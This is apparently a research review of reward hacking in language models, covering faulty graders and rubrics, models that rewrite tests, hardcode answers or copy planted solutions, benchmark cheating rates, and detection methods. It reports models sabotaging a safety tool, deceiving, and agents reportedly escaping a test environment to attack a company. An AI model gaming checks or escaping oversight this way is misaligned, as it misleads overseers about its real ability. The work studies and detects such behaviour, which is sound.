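Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR take shortcuts. None of the models without this training took any, but neither did two OLMo models that had it, nor GPT-5 mini at low effort. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Comparing the two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models is more informative, because version 3.1 had the same kind of training for longer. It took 13 shortcuts across the 1,000 tasks, while the earlier version took none.

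Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual grader and one with the renaming check. In the run with the usual grader, the scores from both checks rose together until about step 250. The usual grader's score then kept climbing while the renaming check's score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared in the run with the renaming check. So the faulty grader caused the shortcuts, at least in this pair of runs on one kind of puzzle. The gap also grew during training, unlike the false positives in Zhang's experiment.

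Some answers phrased the list as a rule, along the lines of "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1, or car 1_1, or …". Helff and colleagues suggest that training may also create pressure to conceal the exploit. A simpler explanation is that the task asks for a rule, so a model that gives a list has to phrase it as one.

### Seven ways to degrade a grader

In most experiments, researchers can check only a model's final answer, and even that imperfectly. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose a task in which a program can also score the reasons a model gives. Each set of access rules in the task allows or blocks requests based on ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. Because only 124,416 combinations of feature values are possible, a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision.

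The model has to explain a decision by citing features. Its true score combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall $R$, the share of a sufficient set of reasons that it cited:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

less a penalty for excessive length or a wrong decision. If three features mattered and the model cites exactly those three, it scores 1. If it cites eight features including those three, recall is still 1 but precision is 3/8, and the score falls to 0.55.

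Arunkumar and colleagues degraded this exact grader in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. Before training, they used a set of prepared explanations to measure each grader's selection error, which is the chance that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half. The model's true score on held-out rules started at 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

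| Grader | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each citation with 15% probability | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
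| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to find the citations | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Training with the two graders that ignored precision led the model to pad its explanations, because citing extra features never lowered its score. In one run with the sufficiency grader, the grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three had determined the decision.

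The grader that checked only the decision soon stopped providing a training signal, because nearly every sample got the decision right. All advantages were zero in 137 of 150 steps. The noisy grader didn't lead to padding, but it lowered the true score below its starting value. This is a much worse result for random noise than Plesner and colleagues found, but the two noise rates aren't comparable, because misreading each of ten features with 15 per cent probability corrupts about 80 per cent of explanations.

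The last three graders did little or no harm. They often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and ranking matters most when training compares samples within a group. The language model's selection error comes from a separate audit on the training rules, and its good result comes from a single run.

Selection error alone doesn't predict the damage. The grader that checked only the decision had by far the largest selection error but did less damage than the sufficiency grader, because it hardly changed the model. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply selection error by the share of steps in which the rewards varied. For the same value of this product, graders that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them.

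They then repeated the experiment with new code, a second model and several other changes. The sufficiency grader did damage in all ten repeat runs, although in three the effect was within two standard errors of zero. The damage was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The audit can indicate what kind of failure to expect, but not how bad it will be. The audit also requires an exact measure of good reasoning, which few real tasks have.

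Even the true score could fail to reveal the padding. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the models on access rules adapted from real software, the padding model got the highest average $F_1$, 0.779. It cited almost every feature, so it rarely missed one that mattered. The problem was visible only in its precision, which tied for the lowest.

### When a language model grades against a rubric

When a language model decides which criteria of a rubric an answer meets, the usual reward, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines, is a weighted share of the criteria. If all the weights $w_i$ are positive and $s_i$ is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, it is

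$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

When a rubric's score is the sum of points for each criterion, an answer can make up for a serious omission with easy points. Suppose a rubric for a question about sudden chest pain gives 5 points for telling the reader to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of six minor details. An answer with only the ambulance advice scores 5/11 (0.45), while an answer with only the six details scores 6/11 (0.55). The better answer gets the lower score, even though the rubric contains the right criteria and the grader applied them correctly.

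Rubric-based grading can fail in two other ways. The grader may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the results.

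### Misapplied criteria

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the panel judged about two thirds of the model's newly credited answers to be wrong. This would have been hard to predict from the grader's accuracy before training, when only about 10 per cent of its verdicts on medical answers were false positives. The false-positive rate rose by about as much with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

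The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36 per cent, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements, for example by giving a drug's dose but not how often to take it. In 35 per cent, the grader credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related point in place of the one required. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Like the errors in the arithmetic experiments, these are systematic, and a policy can learn to trigger them.

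The panel can make mistakes too, but results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, support its verdicts. When the policy was trained with the weak grader, its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong grader, the score rose until the end of training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study how such exploitation starts. They plant known biases in a grader so that they can identify when the policy begins to exploit them.

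A grader that is strong enough for one policy may be too weak for a better one. In an exploratory test, Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge programs without running them. Given one correct program and one false positive, both from models of about a billion parameters, it would rate the correct one higher about 90 per cent of the time. For programs DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written itself, the figure was 62 per cent. The drop wasn't clearly due to the model favouring its own work, because another company's model did no better on the same programs. The test covered only two main judges and one benchmark.

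### Omitted criteria

To find out what the rubrics had left out, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the original and trained models, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. Because the same judges reversed their verdict, a misapplied criterion can't be the main explanation.

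Ratings of the trained model's answers on a seven-point scale rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The overall quality rating fell by 1.02 points.

The rubrics encouraged longer answers. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2 per cent of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6 per cent to avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent for the first kind but fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent for the second. Answers grew longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it might mislead. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects in rubrics before training starts.

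Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with different rubric weights, so they present the link between the rubrics' balance and the decline as a correlation. They also trained each configuration only once, and all the judges were language models. HealthBench scores can't show whether training with the strong grader made the answers worse, because HealthBench's rubrics also give about three quarters of their weight to what an answer contains. The scores could therefore rise for the same reason as the training reward.

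## Models that exploit the test instead of solving the task

A model can make a real attempt at a problem and still be rewarded for a wrong program if the test suite has gaps. In other cases the model gives up on the problem, or never tries it, and gets the score by other means. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes AI systems that reached impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the set-up of a task. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found the same systems disavowed such strategies when asked about them, so a misunderstanding of what users want doesn't explain the behaviour.

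### Three routes to an unearned pass

The simplest exploit is to fit the answer to the visible tests, as the stored-answer median function does. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) give a similar example from a model they trained. The model had to write a function that returns the largest divisor of n other than n itself. The two visible tests used 3 and 7, both prime, so the right result was 1 each time. The model's function returned 1 for every input, with a code comment saying that this was to make the test pass. The function is wrong for 15, for example, where the answer is 5.

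A model that can edit files may also change the test or the problem. If asked to write a median function, it could rewrite the test so that any result passes, or replace the input lists in the test with one it can handle. More or better tests don't help if the model can overwrite them.

Finding the answer elsewhere is different, because the user might be happy with it if, for example, an agent copies a correct median function from the web. But the pass doesn't show whether the model can write the function, and training on it reinforces looking for solutions instead of working them out. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, searched a project's version history for information about later versions of the code. Some agents go much further in their search. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI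 agents broke out of the test environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

### A puzzle with an editable test

Cases from large agents show that exploitation happens, but they rarely show which part of training caused it. Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code to find out. It is based on the number game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a space for its answer, and another with the test that checks the answer, and it must return both.

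The model trains on the visible reward, which is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned answer and 0 otherwise. The hidden reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle under the original rules. In the main training runs, Khalifa and colleagues used the hidden reward only for measurement. They count an output as cheating if it earns the visible reward but not the hidden one. Because the goal is exact arithmetic, they can measure cheating without a human judge.

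In one puzzle, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57, which can be reached with 83 − 96/6 − 10. A model with 3 billion parameters tried three sums, wrote that the puzzle might contain an error, and changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote that it had searched exhaustively, then replaced the test with one that accepts anything.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the test. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though the same loophole was available throughout training.

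The models behaved differently when they were first fine-tuned on example solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This is ordinary practice, but o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and its cheating solutions also passed. They made up about 1.2 per cent of the examples, fewer than 200. After fine-tuning, the models still hardly ever cheated. Once reinforcement learning began, several previously honest models started to exploit the test, some within 100 steps. The cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at between 80 and 90 per cent during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3 per cent of puzzles when it always picked the most probable token, and on 85.0 per cent when it sampled more freely.

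Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in the models' earlier training may be the reason, but they did not test this.

A control run shows that the model's cheating depended on the cheating examples, not just on the fine-tuning. When Khalifa and colleagues removed those examples and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles.

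GRPO's arithmetic suggests why so few examples were enough. Suppose a model's honest attempts pass 40 per cent of the time, and it very occasionally rewrites the test, which always passes. The overall pass rate is then about 0.4, which gives each pass an advantage of +1.22 and each fail −0.82. Honest attempts average zero, while the exploit earns +1.22 every time, so training makes the exploit more common. Once half of the outputs are exploits, the pass rate is 0.7, and honest attempts average −0.65. Training now makes honest attempts rarer, including the 40 per cent that would have been right. This fits what happened to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, whose hidden rewards fell as cheating became dominant. But the process can't start unless the exploit appears in some of the samples, and the 200 or so examples may have put it there.

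The examples may also have taught the models how to cheat. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples and cheated on about 60 per cent of puzzles, always changed the target instead. The two models differ in size, so this comparison is weak evidence at best.

### How large a share of cheating examples it takes

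The smaller models that resisted might simply have seen too few cheating examples. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues made fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples each, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent showed cheating, and ran the same training on three models of 3 billion parameters. These were the approximate cheating rates at the end:

| Model | 5% cheating examples | 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 80% |
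| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

Models that saw a larger share of cheating started to cheat earlier. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share affected only how soon the model reached 80 per cent.

The share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B's cheating rate stayed below 20 per cent after fewer than 200 cheating examples in a set of 15,599, but reached 80 per cent after only 100 in a set of 2,000. The larger set also contained about eight times as many honest solutions, so the model may have cheated less because it had learned to solve the puzzles. The result for Qwen2.5-3B is consistent with this explanation. With no examples, its cheating rate rose to about 60 per cent in reinforcement learning, three times the rate it reached after a set with 5 per cent cheating. Khalifa and colleagues don't discuss this difference, but the 1,900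 honest solutions in that set may have left the model with less to gain from cheating.

The instructions limit how much one can conclude about the models' willingness to break rules. The models were asked for edited versions of both files and told that the reward depended on the test passing, but they were not forbidden to change the test. Changing the target clearly contradicts a request to reach it, but a lenient reader could find the rest of the prompt ambiguous.

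### Carrying the habit to other coding tasks

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. A language model labelled a program as cheating if the program copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed values designed to pass them. Real attempts with bugs did not count as cheating. The cheating rate is the share of programs labelled as cheating among those that passed the visible tests.

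For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate rose from 4 per cent before any of the training to 41 per cent after it, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 3 to 38 per cent. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3 per cent after fine-tuning and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning on the puzzles. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, the three models had final rates between 10 and 14 per cent. The labels agreed moderately to substantially with human annotators' labels, so the individual figures are approximate, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a tenfold rise.

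The fine-tuned models had learned to rewrite the test on the puzzles, but on HumanEval they mostly stored answers. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a general tendency to pursue the reward, not just one trick. That is plausible, although the HumanEval problems came in the same two-file format with nearly the same instructions. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would behave this way on a task that looks completely different.

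### Why exploitation appeared in one experiment and not in another

EleutherAI, an open research group, tried to train models to exploit faulty graders and mostly failed. *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own faulty grader, plus a secure grader to check whether a program really solved the problem. The problem descriptions contained hints about the flaw, presented as specifications, logs or error messages. The team trained Qwen 3 models, chiefly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of reinforcement learning. Unless the prompt explicitly asked for exploits, the models learned them very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the faulty and secure graders' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, and much of that gap came from genuine solutions with bugs.

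This result agrees with Countdown-Code on Qwen3-8B, the one model the two experiments share. In Countdown-Code, Qwen3-8B also didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but only after seeing examples.

The exploit in Countdown-Code was also easier to learn through training. The test is in the prompt, and the same change defeats it on every puzzle. In EleutherAI's collection, the model has to deduce a flaw from hints, and an exploit that works on one problem may be useless on the next. EleutherAI had also chosen models that were fairly strong at coding. A model that can already solve a problem gains less by exploiting the grader, since a correct solution earns the same reward.

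EleutherAI's own guess is that the model family matters. The team fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. When prompted for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35 per cent of them. Without such a prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 per cent and Qwen less than 5 per cent. This is good evidence that the two models differ greatly in whether they use exploits unprompted, even though they are about equally able to find them. It doesn't show that Qwen 3 would have kept avoiding exploits under further reinforcement learning, since in Countdown-Code Qwen3-8B also looked harmless right after fine-tuning.

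A cleaner experiment would train the same model on the same problems twice, changing only whether one exploit works on every problem or each problem needs its own. If only the shared exploit spread, the design of the exploit would explain much of the disagreement.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also becomes less trustworthy elsewhere. The Decoder summarises the study in *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to manipulate rewards, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's own training, where those manipulations worked.

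The model learned to cheat, as expected. Six evaluations then measured other kinds of misconduct, none of which it had been trained to commit, and misconduct rose on all six at around the point in training when successful cheating passed 2 per cent of attempts. The model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined malicious users and pretended to follow safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misconduct.

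Two comparisons support the claim that learning to cheat caused the rise in misconduct. The documents alone did not increase misconduct before reinforcement learning began. In a separate run on the same programming tasks, the researchers penalised cheating, and the misconduct scores did not rise.

Ordinary training on human preferences afterwards removed only some of the misbehavior. The model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in programming work, so a developer who checked only conversations would have missed the problem. The amount of misconduct also depended on how the prompt described cheating during training. Strict warnings against cheating led to more misconduct, while explicit permission led to much less. This suggests that whether cheating leads to other misconduct depends partly on whether the model learns to treat cheating as a violation.

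The researchers told the model about the exploits, so the study provides little evidence about how often a model would discover them by itself. One company ran the study and built the model, the environments and the evaluations. The study does show that cheating on programming tests can lead to deception and sabotage in at least one realistic training set-up.

Supervised finetuning experiments give some independent support. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models trained on examples of fairly harmless cheating became more willing to cheat in ways that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. A caveat in the post is that the models may have recognised they were being tested. EleutherAI's results suggest that not every model generalises this way, since Qwen 3 32B barely applied what it had learned to other exploits, let alone to other misconduct.

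### Why published cheating rates differ so much

In late 2026, two projects measured how often current models game tests, and their results look incompatible. Rates on CheatBench, a benchmark run by the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, ranged from 48.2 to 81.5 per cent in September, according to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026). In December, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8 per cent.

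Each scenario in CheatBench contains a planted element that leads to a ready-made answer, and the instructions don't expressly forbid using it. The scenarios cover ten categories of task, including mathematics, research, programming and professional work. In one published case, Anthropic's Opus had failed seven times to design a protein when it found a file of another agent's designs. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, but then read the file in its next command.

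That case is easy to judge because of what the model wrote. Other cases are less clearly cheating. An employee who finds that a colleague has already answered a question would often be right to use the answer. On CheatBench, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had a cheating rate of 5 per cent on certain game tasks but 100 per cent in knowledge work, such as writing reports. The model may be much less honest in knowledge work, or the benchmark may be counting reuse of existing material that is more acceptable there. Infobae reports that CheatBench distinguishes useful references from information that a model shouldn't use, so the rates depend heavily on how it separates the two.

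Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on what it calls ordinary tasks, averaging the rate over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and the test repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. CheatBench's planted answers don't test for such behaviour, and copying a ready-made answer is only a small part of Gray Swan's categories.

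Explicit instructions can change cheating rates as much as the choice of tasks does. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security company Dreadnode. Detailed prohibitions, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more under a prohibition. A test that forbids shortcuts measures something different from one that leaves the model to infer they aren't allowed. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating only if it leaves the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule.

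Task difficulty probably affects cheating too. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. The protein case and the Countdown puzzles both fit this. If so, a benchmark with tasks just beyond a model's ability would produce more cheating than one with tasks it can solve.

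A cheating rate can more than double depending on whether it is measured as a share of passes or of all runs. In Kouremetis's baseline runs, 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating. Models passed only 41.5 per cent of the time, so passes that involved cheating made up about 15 per cent of all runs. The HumanEval rates in Countdown-Code are also shares of passing programs, so they are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's rates, which are shares of runs.

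### What the rankings can support

CheatBench's figure for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 fell within weeks. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* lists it among the September models, none of which scored below 48.2 per cent, but in October IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gave it 39 per cent. The cause may be a change in the tasks, the scoring or the coding tool in which the model ran. In September, each model ran in its developer's own tool where one existed, so those rates reflect the model and tool together.

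The table compares the published figures. The Gray Swan figures that aren't on its main page come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Developer | CheatBench, September | CheatBench, October | Gray Swan, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Astra 48.2% | – | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% |
| Anthropic | – | Claude Opus 5.5 11% | Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% |
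| Google | – | Gemini 75% | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 81.5% | Grok 78% | Grok 4.7 50.9% |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly appears under the same name in both tests, with 11 per cent in one and 4.1 per cent in the other. OpenAI's figures differ much more, at 48.2 and 0.8 per cent, but they come from different versions of Astra as well as different tests. That drop could reflect better training, easier conditions or both, and the figures aren't enough to tell which.

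Comparisons within one test at one date are safer. The gap Gray Swan found between Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is too large to be due to chance if the scenarios are at all representative. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol is not worth interpreting, because a model would average 0.8 per cent over 25 scenarios if it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others.

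*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested models on coding and other tasks in May, also found the highest rates of gaming in a Grok model and the lowest in Claude models. But a developer's name is a poor guide to any one model's rate, since the rates for Google's models span more than 50 percentage points in Gray Swan's test. The paper found gaming in every frontier model it tested, and reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate. This increase is consistent with the experiment by Helff and colleagues, in which a model trained with a faulty grader learned to list cases instead of finding a rule.

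### What exploitation does to a capability estimate

When a model cheats on an evaluation, its score no longer measures how well it does the task. NIST cites a test by Scale AI in which models used web search to look up benchmark answers. Blocking access to Hugging Face, where many of the benchmarks were stored, lowered their performance by about 15 per cent. In Kouremetis's study, excluding cheated passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 per cent to 26.1 per cent. Some models' pass rates were up to five times their rates of honest solutions, so a ranking by pass rate would partly have reflected how often each model cheated.

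The problem is worse for METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

The way cheating is scored can matter so much partly because the horizon is set at a success rate of one half. Suppose that, on tasks that take a person 12 hours, a model succeeds honestly in 45 per cent of runs, cheats successfully in 25 per cent and fails in the rest. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 45 per cent and a horizon below 12 hours, while counting it as success gives a rate of 70 per cent and a horizon above 12 hours, possibly far above. Honest work gets harder as tasks get longer, but an exploit may take no more effort on a 200-hour task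 than on a two-hour one, so the measured success rate can stay above one half even on tasks the model could not solve honestly.

Counting cheated runs as failures gives the more cautious estimate of what the model can do without cheating, but it may be too low because some of those runs might have succeeded if the exploit hadn't been available, as the Countdown puzzle with a missed solution illustrates. Leaving the runs out gives 60 per cent in the same example, but this would overstate the model's ability if it cheats mainly on the tasks that are hardest for it. An evaluator has to remove the exploit and run the tasks again to learn what the model would have done without it.

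## How metric gaming is detected

Evaluators must find gamed runs before they can discount them. Developers have even more reason to look early, because training reinforces any exploit that earns a reward. Some checks need only the grader and can run before training starts. Others compare scores during training or examine what the trained model did.

### Fuzzing the grader

Fuzzing means testing a program with large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs. Developers fuzz a grader by giving it outputs that a model might write and looking for wrong ones that it accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* tried this on graders for simple arithmetic, short Python functions, and tool calls (structured requests for another program to do something, such as schedule a meeting). A script produced outputs with typical faults, such as two contradictory answers, a wrong value in a tool call, or a function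 that prints the expected text instead of returning it. A deliberately buggy grader and a stricter one then checked each output.

The faulty arithmetic grader, for instance, took the first number it found as the answer. If the right answer was 42, it would accept "It isn't 42. Final answer: 43". The table gives the average share of wrong outputs that the faulty graders accepted over ten runs with different random seeds. The stricter graders accepted none of these outputs.

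| Task | Wrong outputs accepted | Most effective single repair |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83.2% | Requiring a marked final answer |
| Tool calls | 86.9% | Checking the values in the call |
| Python functions | 55.7% | Ignoring printed text |

These rates are weak evidence about real graders, because anyone who plants a bug knows which faults will expose it. A smaller test on existing open-source checkers is more informative. One checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong arithmetic outputs. All ten contained the right number but didn't give it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on how strictly the task defines an answer. Another checker, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them, so the test doesn't show whether it would reject a well-formed call with a wrong value.

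The study tested how easily a simple optimiser finds such bugs, without training a language model. The optimiser chose among ready-made output templates and favoured those that the faulty arithmetic grader rewarded. It ended with an average reward of 0.97, although the stricter grader accepted only 15 per cent of its outputs. A separate search of a fixed set of templates found an exploit within two queries to the faulty grader in 94 of 100 trials.

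Fuzzing requires a way to know that an output is wrong, either because the script made it wrong or because a better grader rejects it. A developer who has a better grader and enough compute to run it during training might as well train on it, provided that it doesn't reject too many valid formats. Fuzzing is most useful for finding what to repair in a grader that takes less compute. Unlike Zhang's static audit, which grades only programs the model already writes, fuzzing can reveal errors that the untrained model never makes. But it finds only the kinds of fault written into the script. The percentage of wrong outputs accepted also depends on the script's mix of faults, so it predicts the damage in training poorly and is less useful than the list of those outputs.

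### The gap between the training score and a held-out score

Once training starts, the developer can score the same model in two ways, with the grader that supplies the reward and with a held-out measure of the goal. The gap is the first score minus the second. Wahi recommends reporting both scores as well as the gap, for a reason that two invented runs make clear:

| | Training score | Held-out score | Gap |
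|---|---|---|---|
| Start of both runs | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| End of the first run | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| End of the second run | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The gap doubles in both runs, but the first model has improved a great deal and the second has got worse. The gap alone doesn't distinguish them, and both appear to have improved if you look only at the training score.

A constant gap between the training score and the held-out score can be harmless, however large it is. If a grader adds 10 points to every answer, for example, each rise in the training score still comes with an equal rise in the held-out score. How much the gap has changed since the start of training is therefore more informative than the size of the gap. If the two scores have different scales, the developer can't subtract them but can still see whether one rises while the other falls.

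Wahi describes a commercial system in which an automatic procedure revised a model's instructions instead of its weights. One revision raised a model judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The revised instructions had adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system's precision in identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

For code, the usual held-out measure is a set of hidden tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, checked how well hidden tests identify gaming. They gave 154 hard programming-contest problems to coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They hid 30 per cent of each problem's tests (at most ten) and left the rest in a folder where the agents could read and edit them. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. On review, seven were gaming, three were shortcuts that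 worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed a special case.

The hidden tests also missed three programs from Anthropic's agent, which used a shortcut that passed every test without solving the problem in general. Other programs stored a few answers but failed some of the visible tests, so a search limited to passing programs would have overlooked them. Harder or more varied hidden tests would help catch the shortcuts. The renaming check that Helff and colleagues used on the train puzzles needs no new tests, but it works only for tasks that have an equivalent copy.

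A held-out score is trustworthy only until someone uses it to make decisions. Suppose a developer saves 20 equally good versions of a model, and each version's held-out score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. The version with the highest score will, on average, look 3.7 points better than it is. The model never trained on the held-out problems, but choosing the highest score favours lucky errors, which is how metric interference arises in translation. Using the score to decide when to stop training, or which reward to try next, biases it in the same way. Wahi's remedy is a final set of problems that nobody uses until those decisions are over. A different judge should score them, because new problems scored by the same judge expose overfitting but not over-optimisation.

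### Planting a loophole and recording its use

A widening gap shows that something is wrong but not what the model did. To find out, evaluators can plant a loophole and record which models use it. For example, they can deliberately store a wrong answer to a problem. A model that solves the problem correctly will be marked wrong, so a pass suggests that the model has seen the stored answer. Wahi advises treating a pass as a warning rather than proof, because a coincidence or a bug elsewhere can also produce one.

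Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a general method in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. Their method routes every action through an extra software layer between the model and its task. This layer contains the planted loopholes and a rule for each that returns 1 if an action uses that loophole and 0 otherwise, so no person or model has to interpret the transcript.

They applied the method to 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship, by giving the model a mock file system with up to two loopholes alongside each game. In single-player games, the loopholes were a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's source code. In two-player games, the model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. Twelve models played each game in five series of three rounds. The hack rate is the share of series in which a model used a loophole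 at least once.

The hack rate averaged 17.2 per cent and ranged from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited the planted bug most often, at 34.8 per cent, and inserted text into the opponent's view least often, at 3.8 per cent. A model's rate on one loophole poorly predicted its rate on another. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in 28 per cent of series, while GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent and opened the solution file in 10 per cent. Only five games contained the bug, so each of those percentages rests on about 25 series and small differences between models mean little.

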